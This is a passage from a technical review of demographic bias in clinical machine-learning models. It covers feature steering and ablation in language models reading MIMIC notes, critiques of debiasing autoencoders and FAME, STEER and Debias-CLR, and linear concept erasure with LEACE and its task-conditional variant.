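Features can be difficult to interpret in medical text. A public database of feature descriptions labelled one as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in MIMIC-III it responded to heart-valve replacements. The researchers therefore had another language model write new descriptions based on clinical notes. They could not find a feature specific to White patients in the middle layers, because the candidates responded to any use of "white", including "white blood cell".

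### Steering and ablation

The steering experiment tested whether the race-related feature affects a model's answers. Each model read a hospital-course summary, stated the patient's race and said whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The researchers raised the feature's value by

α × z_max,

where z_max is the highest value of any feature at that point and α sets the strength. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Steering with features for White patients, taken from later layers, changed it by −1 and +9 points. None of the models' explanations after steering mentioned race as a reason.

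This is good evidence that the feature influences the answers, but weaker evidence about race itself. The feature also responds to incarceration and violence, so raising it may have suggested a violent history as well as a Black patient. The researchers also chose α partly by how often it produced a "yes", which probably made the effect look larger. They ran a cleaner test in their risk-prediction experiment by adding the patient's race to the note.

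Before that, they tested ablation on a simpler task. They asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition, including the patient's race, and generated 500 descriptions each time.

| Condition | Model | Black patients, no intervention | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Smaller | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Smaller | 85% | 71% | 52% |
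| Uterine fibroids | Larger | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation reduced the share of Black patients more than the instruction did. The share should be above zero, since fibroids and gestational hypertension are more common among Black women, but the original figures greatly exaggerated the association.

Risk prediction was more difficult. The researchers took MIMIC-IV summaries that did not directly discuss the condition in question and made two versions of each, one describing the patient as African-American and the other as White. They asked whether the patient was at risk and measured

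D = log(P(yes) / P(no)).

The difference in D between the two versions shows the effect of the stated race. It was 0.15 for cocaine abuse and 0.18 for gestational hypertension in the smaller model, and 0.51 for uterine fibroids in the larger one. A difference of 0.51 means that if the model gave "yes" a 50% chance for a White patient, it would give "yes" a 62% chance for an otherwise identical Black patient.

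This time, Ahsan and Wallace ablated every feature they had linked to race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The racial difference shrank by only 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension. In the fibroids example, the 62% chance would fall to about 61%. Ablation had no effect for cocaine abuse or in either model's decisions about pain treatment, and ablating features in five layers at once worked no better. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tests, but it overcorrected in the cocaine abuse test.

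The researchers suggest that race is stored in fewer places when a model performs a simple task, but is spread out and mixed with clinical concepts in a realistic one. An earlier study, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Wallace and others, 2025), supports the first part. When a model generated a fictional patient with a given condition, information about the patient's sex was concentrated in a middle layer, at the last token of the condition's name. Replacing the activations there with amplified ones from the word "male" made every generated patient male and changed little else.

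The tasks also differ in whether the model generates the patient's race or reads it in the note. When a model generates a patient with a history of cocaine abuse, it must also generate a race. A feature that responds to both cocaine and Black identity could link the two, and ablating it breaks that link. In the risk-prediction test, the note already states the patient's race. By the middle layers, the model may have spread that information to many other features, which ablation leaves in place.

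Ablating more features might not solve the problem, because some features that carry racial information also represent illnesses. A feature that responds to both Black identity and gestational hypertension helps predict race, but removing it could make the model worse at recognizing dangerously high blood pressure in a pregnant patient.

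## Debiased patient representations learned from structured records

Adversarial training removed little demographic information from a language model trained on MIMIC-III notes. Such information is also hard to remove from structured records, such as vital signs, laboratory values and billing codes, because traces of a patient's sex or race are spread over many columns. Several research groups have tried to learn fairer representations of these records, often combined with notes. Two of the four methods below are autoencoders, networks trained to compress a record and then reconstruct it, and a third uses autoencoders to process vital signs.

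### How an autoencoder represents a patient

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a record x into a shorter vector h, and a decoder, which turns h into a reconstruction x′:

h = f(Wx + c)

x′ = g(W′h + c′).

Here W and W′ are tables of weights, c and c′ are constants, and f and g are simple non-linear functions. Deeper autoencoders stack several such layers. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared difference between each record and its reconstruction:

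loss = (1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖².

The vector h is too short to store every value separately, so the network has to learn patterns that link the values. In a denoising autoencoder, the encoder receives a corrupted copy of the record and the decoder has to reproduce the original, which discourages memorising. Training requires no outcome label, so researchers can use the same h for several prediction tasks.

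This loss does not penalise the network for storing demographic information, and storing it can lower the loss. Men have higher average weight, haemoglobin and creatinine than women, so a single number that separates the sexes helps to reconstruct all three.

### Fair Patient Model: weighting the reconstruction error

The simplest of the four methods changes only how much each patient counts in the loss. Sivarajkumar, Huang and Wang (2023), in *Fair Patient Model*, trained a denoising autoencoder on 35,351 adults in MIMIC-III with the loss

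loss = (1/n) Σ wᵢ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖², where wᵢ = 1 / (frequency of patient i's group).

The groups were women (15,350 patients) and men (20,001), so an error in reconstructing a woman's record counted 1.30 times as much as the same error for a man. This gave the two sexes equal total weight but did not remove information about sex. The inputs included demographic details, so reproducing them lowered the loss.

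The records had 16,865 structured features, including laboratory results, diagnoses and procedures, and 100 topic weights computed from the notes. The encoder reduced each record to 500 numbers. XGBoost, a separate classifier that combines many decision trees, then used these numbers to predict death within 30, 60 or 90 days or one year.

Sivarajkumar and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary denoising autoencoder and with one trained on data reweighted by sex and outcome. They used three measures of fairness. The flag ratio is the share of men flagged divided by the share of women flagged, and 1 means demographic parity. The recall gap should be 0. The odds ratio is

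(false-positive rate in men / false-positive rate in women) × (share of deaths missed in men / share of deaths missed in women),

and it should be 1. The table adds a rule that predicts survival for everyone, with its accuracy calculated from the cohort's deaths.

| Death within | Method | Flag ratio | Recall gap | Odds ratio | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Ordinary autoencoder | 0.17 | 0.030 | 0.14 | 83.8% | 0.651 |
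| | Fair Patient Model | 1.16 | 0.042 | 1.28 | 83.8% | 0.649 |
| | Reweighted data | 3.05 | 0.087 | 3.83 | 83.6% | 0.647 |
| | Always predict survival | – | 0 | – | 84.0% | 0.5 |
| 60 days | Ordinary autoencoder | 0.56 | 0.246 | 0.20 | 81.3% | 0.618 |
| | Fair Patient Model | 1.08 | 0.009 | 1.08 | 81.3% | 0.658 |
| | Reweighted data | 1.13 | 0.045 | 1.42 | 80.8% | 0.645 |
| | Always predict survival | – | 0 | – | 81.4% | 0.5 |
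| 90 days | Ordinary autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.147 | 0.51 | 79.5% | 0.653 |
| | Fair Patient Model | 1.14 | 0.047 | 1.27 | 79.5% | 0.668 |
| | Reweighted data | 1.95 | 0.085 | 0.09 | 79.1% | 0.611 |
| | Always predict survival | – | 0 | – | 79.6% | 0.5 |
| One year | Ordinary autoencoder | 1.02 | 0.103 | 0.73 | 70.9% | 0.677 |
| | Fair Patient Model | 0.97 | 0.034 | 0.83 | 71.9% | 0.690 |
| | Reweighted data | 1.49 | 0.015 | 1.59 | 69.5% | 0.609 |
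| | Always predict survival | – | 0 | – | 71.2% | 0.5 |

Fair Patient Model came closer to the ideal value than the ordinary autoencoder in 10 of the 12 comparisons. One exception was the recall gap for 30-day deaths, which grew from 0.030 to 0.042. Sivarajkumar and colleagues describe this increase as better fairness, although they define a gap of zero as ideal. The other exception was the flag ratio for one-year deaths, where the ordinary autoencoder was closer to 1.

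The increase in the 30-day gap is too small to show that the method did harm. If the researchers tested on a fifth of the patients, about 510 women and 620 men in the test set died within 30 days, which gives the recall gap a margin of error of at least 2 points. The ordinary autoencoder's small gap isn't impressive either. With that autoencoder, the classifier flagged women nearly six times as often as men, yet recall differed by only 3 points. Assuming the test patients resembled the whole cohort, these figures are compatible with an accuracy of 83.8% only if the classifier detected at most about 7% of deaths among women and 4% among men. The recall gap can hardly be large when the classifier detects so few deaths in either group.

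The improvements at 60 and 90 days are larger, but the baseline seems unstable. The 30-day and 60-day tasks have nearly the same labels, because 86% of the patients who died within 60 days had died within 30. Yet the ordinary autoencoder's recall gap was 0.030 at 30 days and 0.246 at 60. Amir and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can greatly alter the gaps of MIMIC-III classifiers, and Sivarajkumar and colleagues do not report repeated runs.

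Besides the weighting, the two autoencoders had different activation functions, learning rates (0.001 for the ordinary one and 0.01 for Fair Patient Model) and batch sizes (128 and 32 patients, respectively). Any of these differences could affect which patients the classifier flags. The appendix also mentions a fairness constraint that penalises differences between the representations of protected groups, but the published loss has no such term. The experiment therefore can't show that weighting the reconstruction error caused the improvement.

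Fair Patient Model's average accuracy over the four tasks was weak at 79.1%, the same as predicting survival for every patient. It beat that rule only for one-year deaths. Its AUROC of 0.65 to 0.69 is somewhat better than chance, but low for a model with access to diagnoses and procedures from the hospital stay. The benchmark's LSTM reached an AUROC of 0.86 for in-hospital death using 17 variables from the first 48 hours. The tasks differ, so the results are only loosely comparable, but the autoencoder may have lost much of the useful information. The appendix also lists an input layer for only 100 numbers, although the data has 16,965 columns.

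The odds ratio is also flawed because it multiplies two ratios that can cancel out. Suppose the false-positive rate is 20% in men and 10% in women, and the model misses 30% of men's deaths and 60% of women's. The odds ratio is then 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is supposed to indicate fairness, although each error rate is twice as high in one sex as in the other. Lowering the threshold for one sex produces this pattern. One entry in the table looks like a copying error, because the original gives 0.0853 for both the odds ratio and the recall gap for reweighted data at 90 days.

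Sivarajkumar and colleagues argue that their Fair Patient Model also preserves clinical features better, but their figures do not support this. The training losses they compare are on different scales, because one includes the weights and the other does not. Among the ten features each autoencoder reconstructed best, Fair Patient Model's errors were about twice as large.

### FAME: weighting types of data

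A hospital record contains several types of data, and some may lead to more unequal errors than others. In *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME*, Hooman, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to give more weight to the types that produce more equal errors. FAME trains its encoders directly on the prediction task instead of using an autoencoder, and combines their outputs into one representation.

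The researchers used data from the first intensive-care stays of 33,721 MIMIC-III patients, divided into demographics, structured clinical measurements and notes. BEHRT, a Transformer designed for health records, processed the demographics and measurements, and BioClinicalBERT, a language model trained on clinical text, processed the notes. The tasks were to predict death in intensive care (10.1% of patients), a long stay (14.8%) and mechanical ventilation (90.0%).

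To measure fairness, they adapted the Error Distribution Disparity Index (EDDI). Let ER be the overall share of wrong predictions and ERₛ the share in group s. Each group's deviation is

eₛ = (ERₛ − ER) / max(ER, 1 − ER).

The original index averages these deviations, so positive and negative ones can cancel out. For k groups, Hooman and colleagues use

EDDI = (1/k) √(Σ eₛ²),

and then average over age, race and insurance. If two groups have error rates of 8% and 12% and the overall rate is 10%, the original index is 0 and the new one is 1.6%.

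Deviations never cancel in the new index, but it shrinks as the number of groups grows. With ten groups, five at 8% and five at 12%, it falls to 0.7%, even though the groups differ by just as much. The index can also be low when one small group has a large error. With five racial groups and an overall error rate of 10%, an EDDI of 0.44% could mean that one group has an error rate 2 points above average. Because the index uses overall error, it depends on how common the outcome is in each group, as do the error rates in Chen, Johansson and Sontag's study of MIMIC-III notes.

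### FAME's weighting rule and loss

Each of the three types of data starts with a weight of one-third. After each pass through the training data, the weight of type m changes to

w_m(new) = w_m(old) + γ × (largest EDDI of any type − EDDI_m).

FAME then divides the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Suppose γ = 1 and the EDDI is 3% for demographic details, 2% for measurements and 1% for notes. The weights change from 0.333 each to 0.324, 0.333 and 0.343. The combined representation is

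z = Σ w_m × (z_m W_m),

where z_m is the representation of data type m and W_m is a set of weights learned in training. In the full version, FAME places the three weighted parts side by side instead of adding them. It also multiplies every number by a learned value between 0 and 1, called a gate, which can reduce the influence of single features.

The total loss is

L = L_prediction + λ × L_EDDI,

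where λ controls the emphasis on fairness. Hooman and colleagues chose λ = 0.8.

The rule depends on an EDDI for each type of data, which FAME gets from untrained single-layer classifiers. Their predictions are close to arbitrary, so the distribution of their errors is weak evidence of whether notes or measurements lead to fair predictions.

The rule also has limited control over how much each type contributes. If FAME halves w_m, training can double W_m and leave the product unchanged. The optimiser mildly penalises large weights, which makes this harder but does not prevent it.

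A similar doubt applies to the fairness term in the loss. Training requires a gradient, but an error rate counts wrong yes-or-no predictions, so it usually doesn't change when a network's weights change slightly. Researchers normally replace the count with a smooth approximation, but Hooman and colleagues do not describe one. When they varied λ from 0.2 to 1.0, the highest value gave the worst EDDI, the opposite of what a working fairness term should do. They attribute this to underfitting, meaning the model had not learned the task properly.

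### What FAME achieved

The table gives averages over five runs. The odds gap is the average of the differences between groups in recall and false-positive rate. The baselines were a model without demographic inputs, a model with adversarial debiasing, Fair Patient Model, and FairEHR-CLP, which trains on artificial patients with the same medical history but different demographic details.

| Method, on MIMIC-III | Death: AUROC | Death: EDDI | Death: odds gap | Ventilation: AUROC | Ventilation: EDDI | Ventilation: odds gap |
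|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demographic inputs | 0.90 | 0.79% | 5.8% | 0.78 | 1.29% | 2.6% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.93 | 2.40% | 9.9% | 0.84 | 1.73% | 15.7% |
| Fair Patient Model | 0.93 | 6.94% | 14.1% | 0.83 | 7.51% | 13.5% |
| FairEHR-CLP | 0.92 | 8.84% | 16.1% | 0.84 | 9.67% | 16.4% |
| FAME | 0.94 | 0.44% | 4.3% | 0.84 | 2.77% | 0.6% |

FAME had the best results on all three measures for predicting death. The model without demographic inputs came second on both fairness measures, far ahead of the three more elaborate baselines, though its AUROC was lower. Fair Patient Model performed poorly on fairness here, but it was designed to balance the sexes, whereas this comparison covered age, race and insurance.

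For ventilation, FAME had the smallest odds gap but a larger EDDI than two of the baselines. This could happen if the model predicted ventilation for almost every patient. Recall and false-positive rates would then be close to 100% in every group, but error rates would still differ because the share of patients without ventilation differs between groups. This is plausible because the label counts oxygen therapy as mechanical ventilation, which is why 90% of patients are positive.

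The results for long stays are implausibly good. FAME reached an AUROC and an AUPRC of 1.00, which would mean it perfectly predicted from the first day who would stay at least a week. (The paper gives the cut-off as seven days in most places and three days in one.) The AUROC was 0.76 with structured measurements alone and 0.96 with notes alone. The scores are probably this high because the notes came from later in the stay. Hooman and colleagues write that they used only the first 24 hours of data, but they describe a preprocessing step that joined the notes from each patient's whole first intensive-care stay. A longer stay produces more notes, so the amount of text would reveal how long the patient stayed.

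FAME's EDDI for long stays was only 0.02%, but the model made almost no errors on this task, so its error rates could hardly differ between groups. The same leak could inflate the results for death, since notes written in a patient's last hours often say that the patient is dying.

Hooman and colleagues also tested parts of FAME separately. These are the results for death:

| Version | AUROC | AUPRC | EDDI | Odds gap |
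|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured measurements only | 0.83 | 0.40 | 2.08% | 5.2% |
| Notes only | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.82% | 4.8% |
| All data, equal weights | 0.93 | 0.74 | 1.39% | 6.9% |
| All data, gates only | 0.86 | 0.40 | 6.82% | 15.5% |
| All data, fairness weights only | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.66% | 7.0% |
| Full FAME | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.44% | 4.3% |

With the fairness weights alone, the model did slightly worse than with equal weights on all four measures. The gates alone made it much worse. But combining the two gave the best result, which the researchers interpret as the two parts complementing each other. They may be right, but they do not test why the combination works or report how much the results varied between the five runs. For ventilation, the fairness weights alone also made both fairness measures worse than equal weights did. The weights alone improved fairness only for long stays,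 the task with the implausible results.

Much of FAME's fairness advantage in predicting death seems to come from the notes. A model that used only the notes had an EDDI of 0.82% and an odds gap of 4.8%, close to FAME's 0.44% and 4.3%. FAME's clearest gain was for race, where its EDDI averaged 0.47% over the three tasks, compared with 5.31% for the version with only fairness weights. But that version did better for age (0.99% against 1.85%).

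### STEER: a separate compartment for demographic information

Fair Patient Model and FAME try to equalize errors without controlling where the representation stores demographic information. Liao and Voldman, whose probes predicted sex, age and race from the hidden layers of MIMIC-IV models, developed STEER to separate this information from the rest. STEER divides the representation into a sensitive part, b, which should contain the protected attribute, and a non-sensitive part, z, which should contain everything else. A hospital could then discard b and predict from z alone. Liao and Voldman called the same method TIMESPAN in a 2023 preprint, *Learning Patient Static Information from Time-series EHR*.

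STEER is a variational autoencoder. For each record x, its encoder produces a probability distribution over possible representations, written q(z, b | x), instead of a single vector. Training keeps these distributions close to a standard bell curve, p(z, b), which makes the representation smoother and easier to divide. With a for the protected attribute and T for the length of the stay, training maximises

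L = (β/T) × {E[log p(x | z, b)] − D(q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b))}
 + α × E[log p(a | b)]
 − γ × D(q(z, b) ‖ q(z) Πⱼ q(bⱼ))
 − θ × L_task.

E is an average, and D measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The four terms have different purposes:

- The β term rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the representation close to the bell curve.
- The α term rewards b for predicting the protected attribute.
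- The γ term penalises any statistical dependence between z and b, and between the components of b if there are several. STEER estimates it with an adversary that tries to distinguish real pairs of z and b from shuffled ones.
- The θ term penalises errors on the clinical task, which uses only z.

The main experiment predicted SOFA, the organ-failure score, 24 hours ahead at every hour of a stay. The inputs were 108 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory tests and treatments. Liao and Voldman set β to 0.0001, and α and γ to 0.5. With θ = 5 and the reconstruction term divided by the length of the stay, STEER gave these results on MIMIC-IV:

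| Attribute | AUROC for the attribute, original record | AUROC for the attribute, sensitive part b | SOFA error, ordinary model | SOFA error, non-sensitive part z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.857 | 0.817 | 1.69 | 1.75 (+3.6%) |
| Age (67 or over) | 0.876 | 0.841 | 1.69 | 1.73 (+2.4%) |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.833 | 0.755 | 1.69 | 1.76 (+4.1%) |

The error is the root mean square error in SOFA points, on a scale from 0 to 24. The increase is small, and the 95% intervals overlap. For example, the interval is 1.65 to 1.74 for the ordinary model and 1.70 to 1.80 for the model debiased for sex.

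The value of θ affected the balance between the two aims. At θ = 1, the SOFA error was 1.91 for each attribute, 13% above the ordinary model's. At θ = 5, without the adjustment for length of stay, the error fell to between 1.74 and 1.78, but b became slightly worse at predicting each attribute.

The SOFA error increased much more when STEER separated sex, age and race at the same time. It rose to 1.90, which is 12% above the ordinary model's error, compared with increases of 2.4% to 4.1% for a single attribute. Raising α to 2 and 5, to put more demographic information into b, increased the error to 2.09 and 2.91.

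### What remains in the non-sensitive part

STEER is meant to keep demographic information out of z, but the published tests examine b. Liao and Voldman measure what they call disentanglement by how well b predicts the demographic attribute. A high score shows that b contains this information, but not that z is free of it. If an autoencoder stored a patient's sex in both parts, b would score just as well, and discarding b would still leave that information in z.

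The direct way to test whether z still encodes sex, age or race is to train a new probe to predict them from z. Neither the preprint nor the 2024 journal article reports such a probe in its main text. Both describe applying STEER to eICU and to mortality prediction, but without a probe of z, those results don't show whether it still encodes these attributes.

The γ term should push demographic information out of z, but it may not remove all of it. The term relies on an adversary, and Elazar and Goldberg found that a new classifier could recover information that an adversary had failed to detect in text representations. It also penalizes the link between z and b, not between z and the attribute itself. If b were the same number for every patient, it would be independent of z and the penalty would be zero, even if z revealed every patient's sex. The α term is meant to prevent this but succeeds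 only partly. For race, b reached an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.833 for the original record. Some of the missing racial information may have stayed in z.

The clinical task also limits how much information about sex can be removed from z. SOFA includes a kidney score based on creatinine, which is higher on average in men. To predict SOFA well, z has to keep information about creatinine, and therefore some about sex. A probe would show whether sex can barely be predicted from z or can be predicted almost as well as from the full record, which allows a score of 0.857.

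Liao and Voldman did not compare SOFA errors between women and men, older and younger patients, or Black and White patients, so their results show how much the division reduces accuracy but not whether it makes predictions fairer.

### Debias-CLR: contrast with an artificial patient

Another way to hide an attribute is to train a model to give the same representation to two versions of a patient that differ only in that attribute. *Debias-CLR* (Agarwal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) did this with data from 1,200 heart-failure patients, who had 2,429 stays at UI Health in Chicago between 2016 and 2021. It did not use MIMIC or eICU.

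The researchers represented each stay as a vector of 2,136 numbers: 768 from a clinical language model applied to the diagnoses, 768 from the same model applied to the procedure reports, and 100 for each of six vital signs from an autoencoder. To create an artificial counterpart for each stay, they identified the half of these numbers that were most informative about sex and replaced them with the average values for the opposite sex, leaving the rest unchanged. They repeated the procedure for Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients.

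Training used a contrastive loss. If zᵢ is the new representation of a stay and zⱼ that of its counterpart, the loss is

ℓ = −log [exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(zᵢ, z_k)/τ)],

where sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near from distant vectors. The loss is small when a stay is close to its counterpart and far from the others in the same training batch.

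The counterparts are unrealistic because every woman's counterpart has the same 1,068 average male values, whatever her illness. The network can most easily match women with these counterparts by ignoring the values altogether, including any clinical information they contain. For example, a heart rate pattern that differs slightly between the sexes may also be a sign of arrhythmia.

Agarwal and colleagues measured bias with an association score borrowed from research on word vectors. The score is the difference between two groups' representations in their average similarity to a set of clinical categories, such as chronic heart disease, divided by the standard deviation. A score of 0 means no difference.

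| Attribute and source of the clinical categories | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, diagnoses | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sex, procedure reports | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ethnicity, diagnoses | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ethnicity, procedure reports | −1.0 | 0.3 |

The scores moved towards zero, but they are hard to trust. Before debiasing, the score for ethnicity and procedure reports was −0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and −1.0 when the researchers trained on 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the data, and a measure that changes sign like this is a poor baseline. How they calculated the scores is also unclear, because cosine similarity requires two vectors of equal length, but the representations have 2,136 numbers and the clinical categories have only 12.

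The researchers trained classifiers to predict sex and ethnicity from the original features, with accuracies of up to 70.2% and 86.3%, respectively. Repeating this test after debiasing would have been easy, but they did not report doing so. They also did not compare errors between women and men or between ethnic groups.

Debiasing had little effect on how accurately the best classifier predicted whether a stay would last more than a week. Accuracy rose from 76.0% to 76.5% after debiasing for sex, and from 83.6% to 84.2% after debiasing for ethnicity. The two starting figures should be the same, since the features and the task are the same. They may differ because the researchers generated artificial records to balance the groups. These would make up a larger share of the ethnicity data, where only 510 of the 2,429 stays were by Hispanic patients.

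### What each study tested

To support a claim that a representation is debiased, a study would ideally probe the representation a hospital would use, compare errors between groups, measure the loss of accuracy, and repeat the tests on other patients.

| Method | Data | Could a probe still read the attribute? | Were errors compared between groups? | Overall performance | Data from other hospitals |
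|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Patient Model | MIMIC-III | Not tested | Yes, by sex | AUROC 0.65–0.69; average accuracy equal to always predicting survival | None |
| FAME | MIMIC-III | Not tested | Yes, by age, race and insurance | AUROC 0.94 for death and 0.84 for ventilation; implausible 1.00 for long stays | None |
| STEER | MIMIC-IV | Main results cover only the part to be discarded | No | SOFA error up 2.4–4.1% for one attribute, 12% or more for three | Also applied to eICU |
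| Debias-CLR | UI Health, Chicago | Tested only before debiasing | No, only an association score | Accuracy for length of stay almost unchanged | None |

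## What erasing a demographic attribute costs and what it leaves behind

Liao and Voldman did not show that STEER's debiased representation was free of the protected attribute. Concept erasure can offer stronger assurance. It transforms a finished representation, without retraining the model that produced it, so that a given type of probe provably cannot recover the attribute. But other types of probe may still recover it, and when death rates differ between groups, hiding the attribute also removes information about the risk of death.

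### Linear erasure with LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear probe can do better at predicting patients' groups than giving every patient the same prediction if and only if all groups have the same average representation. Representations that prevent linear probes from doing better are called linearly guarded. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear probe computes a weighted sum, so its average score in a group equals its score for the group's average representation. Every group therefore gets the same average score, and varying the scores within a group cannot reduce the expected error under the usual training losses.

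LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal with the formula

r′ = r − W⁻¹ P W (r − μ),

where r is a patient's representation and μ is the average over all patients. W rescales the data so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P keeps only the part that lies along the difference between the group averages, and W⁻¹ reverses the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original representation. With two groups, it removes a single direction. Of all the linear transformations that equalize the averages, this one changes the data least, measured by the average squared change.

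In an invented example, a representation consists of creatinine and urea, both standardized, with a correlation of 0.5. Two groups differ only in average creatinine. Setting every patient's creatinine to the overall average would hide the group from linear probes. LEACE instead replaces creatinine with half the patient's urea value, which is the best linear prediction of creatinine from urea. This hides the group equally well and lowers the average squared change from 1 to 0.75. The model still loses any information about the kidneys that was in creatinine but not in urea.

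Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT representations of short biographies, removing gender and then predicting profession. Logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance. The profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and its typical recall gap between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement. The retrained result is more relevant to a hospital that trains a new model on erased representations.

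### What other probes can still find

Two groups can have the same average but differ in other ways. Suppose one number in a representation follows a normal distribution with the same average in both groups, but a standard deviation of 1 in one and 2 in the other. A linear probe can't use this number to distinguish the groups, but a probe that uses the number's distance from the average can, with an AUROC of 0.70.

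He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested LEACE on photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. After erasure, linear probes reached average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The linear probes scored slightly above 0.5 because LEACE's guarantee against them holds exactly only for the data used to fit it.

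A model's predictions can also leak an attribute that linear probes cannot recover. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, prove that under certain assumptions, a linear model's yes-or-no predictions do not leak such an attribute. Predictions among three or more classes can reveal it completely. The guarantee can therefore apply to a model that predicts mortality, but not to one that sorts patients into several length-of-stay categories.

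### How much the outcome alone reveals

If two groups have death rates p₁ and p₂, the outcome alone distinguishes them with an AUROC of ½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|. Röösli and colleagues report death rates of 12.9% for White patients and 9.2% for Black patients in the MIMIC-III mortality cohort. Suppose someone picks one patient at random from each group and must guess which is White, knowing only whether each died. The best strategy is to choose the patient who died, or toss a coin if both had the same outcome.

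| Outcomes of the two patients | Probability | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| White patient died, Black patient survived | 0.129 × 0.908 = 11.7% | 100% |
| Black patient died, White patient survived | 0.092 × 0.871 = 8.0% | 0% |
| Same outcome | 80.3% | 50% |

The AUROC is therefore 0.117 + ½ × 0.803, or about 0.52. It is 0.58 for the youngest and oldest age groups, which have death rates of 5.6% and 21.8%.

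He and colleagues prove that no probe can exceed this ceiling if a representation contains no information about race beyond what the outcome provides. Liao and Voldman's probes of MIMIC-IV mortality models distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of about 0.80. The ceiling comes from MIMIC-III data, but the ceiling for MIMIC-IV is unlikely to be much higher. In Plečko and colleagues' MIMIC-IV data, death rates differed by 0.8 percentage points, which gives a ceiling of 0.504.

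Almost all of the leakage must therefore be conditional, meaning it remains among patients with the same outcome. At MIMIC-III's death rates, about 80% of Black-White pairs have the same outcome. Even a probe that correctly ranked every pair with different outcomes would need an AUROC of about 0.75 within same-outcome pairs to reach 0.80 overall.

This conditional leakage may reflect pulse-oximeter error, real differences in illness or both.

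### Why one representation cannot hide an attribute both ways

He and colleagues prove that when the outcome and the attribute are associated, a representation that keeps a linear outcome signal cannot hide the attribute from linear probes both overall and among patients with the same outcome. The proof is short. Take any linear score, and let g₁ be its average among patients who died and g₀ its average among survivors. Suppose the score hides race among patients with the same outcome, so that g₁ and g₀ are the same for every racial group. In a group with death rate p, the average score is

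g₀ + p (g₁ − g₀),

and the difference between two groups is

(p₁ − p₂)(g₁ − g₀).

The score also hides race overall only if this difference is zero. If the death rates differ, that requires g₁ to equal g₀, so patients who died and patients who survived get the same average score.

Suppose a score averages 100 among patients who died and 0 among survivors, regardless of race. With MIMIC-III's death rates, it averages 12.9 for White patients and 9.2 for Black patients. Raising every Black patient's score by 3.7 points would equalize these averages. But Black survivors would then average 3.7 and White survivors 0, so a survivor's score would give information about race.

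Nonlinear erasure cannot avoid a version of the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. If a representation is completely independent of race but still predicts death, it must contain some information about race among patients with the same outcome.

If men and women die at equal rates, the conflict disappears, but overall erasure is still not sufficient. Suppose half of the patients in each sex die, and a representation contains a single number that is 1 for women who died and men who survived, and 0 for everyone else. Nobody can infer anything about a patient's sex from the number alone, but anyone who also knows whether the patient died can determine it exactly.

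### A task-conditional version of LEACE

He and colleagues' alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the differences among patients with the same outcome. The covariance between a representation R and group membership A has three parts:

Cov(R, A) = (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ + q (1 − q)(s₁ − s₀)(m₁ − m₀).

Here q is the overall death rate. The subscript 1 refers to patients who died and 0 to survivors. For each outcome, c is the covariance between R and A, s is the share of patients in the group, and m is the average representation. LEACE makes the whole sum zero. TC-LEACE makes c₀ and c₁ zero and leaves the last term, which exists only because death rates differ.

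The method uses the LEACE formula but removes up to two directions, one estimated from patients who died and one from survivors. Fitting it requires each patient's group and outcome, but neither is needed to apply it to new patients.

He and colleagues tested both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The outcome was pneumothorax, or air around the lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which drains that air. The test therefore hid treatment history rather than a demographic attribute. About 88% of X-rays with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, a far stronger association than any in the MIMIC-III examples.

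| AUROC on new X-rays | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Predicting pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting the tube, all X-rays together | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting the tube among X-rays with the same diagnosis, best probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting the tube among X-rays with the same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

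LEACE passed two common checks. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit it, and the best probe on all X-rays together scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But a probe given the diagnosis still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. An audit that doesn't account for the outcome can therefore miss most of what a representation reveals.

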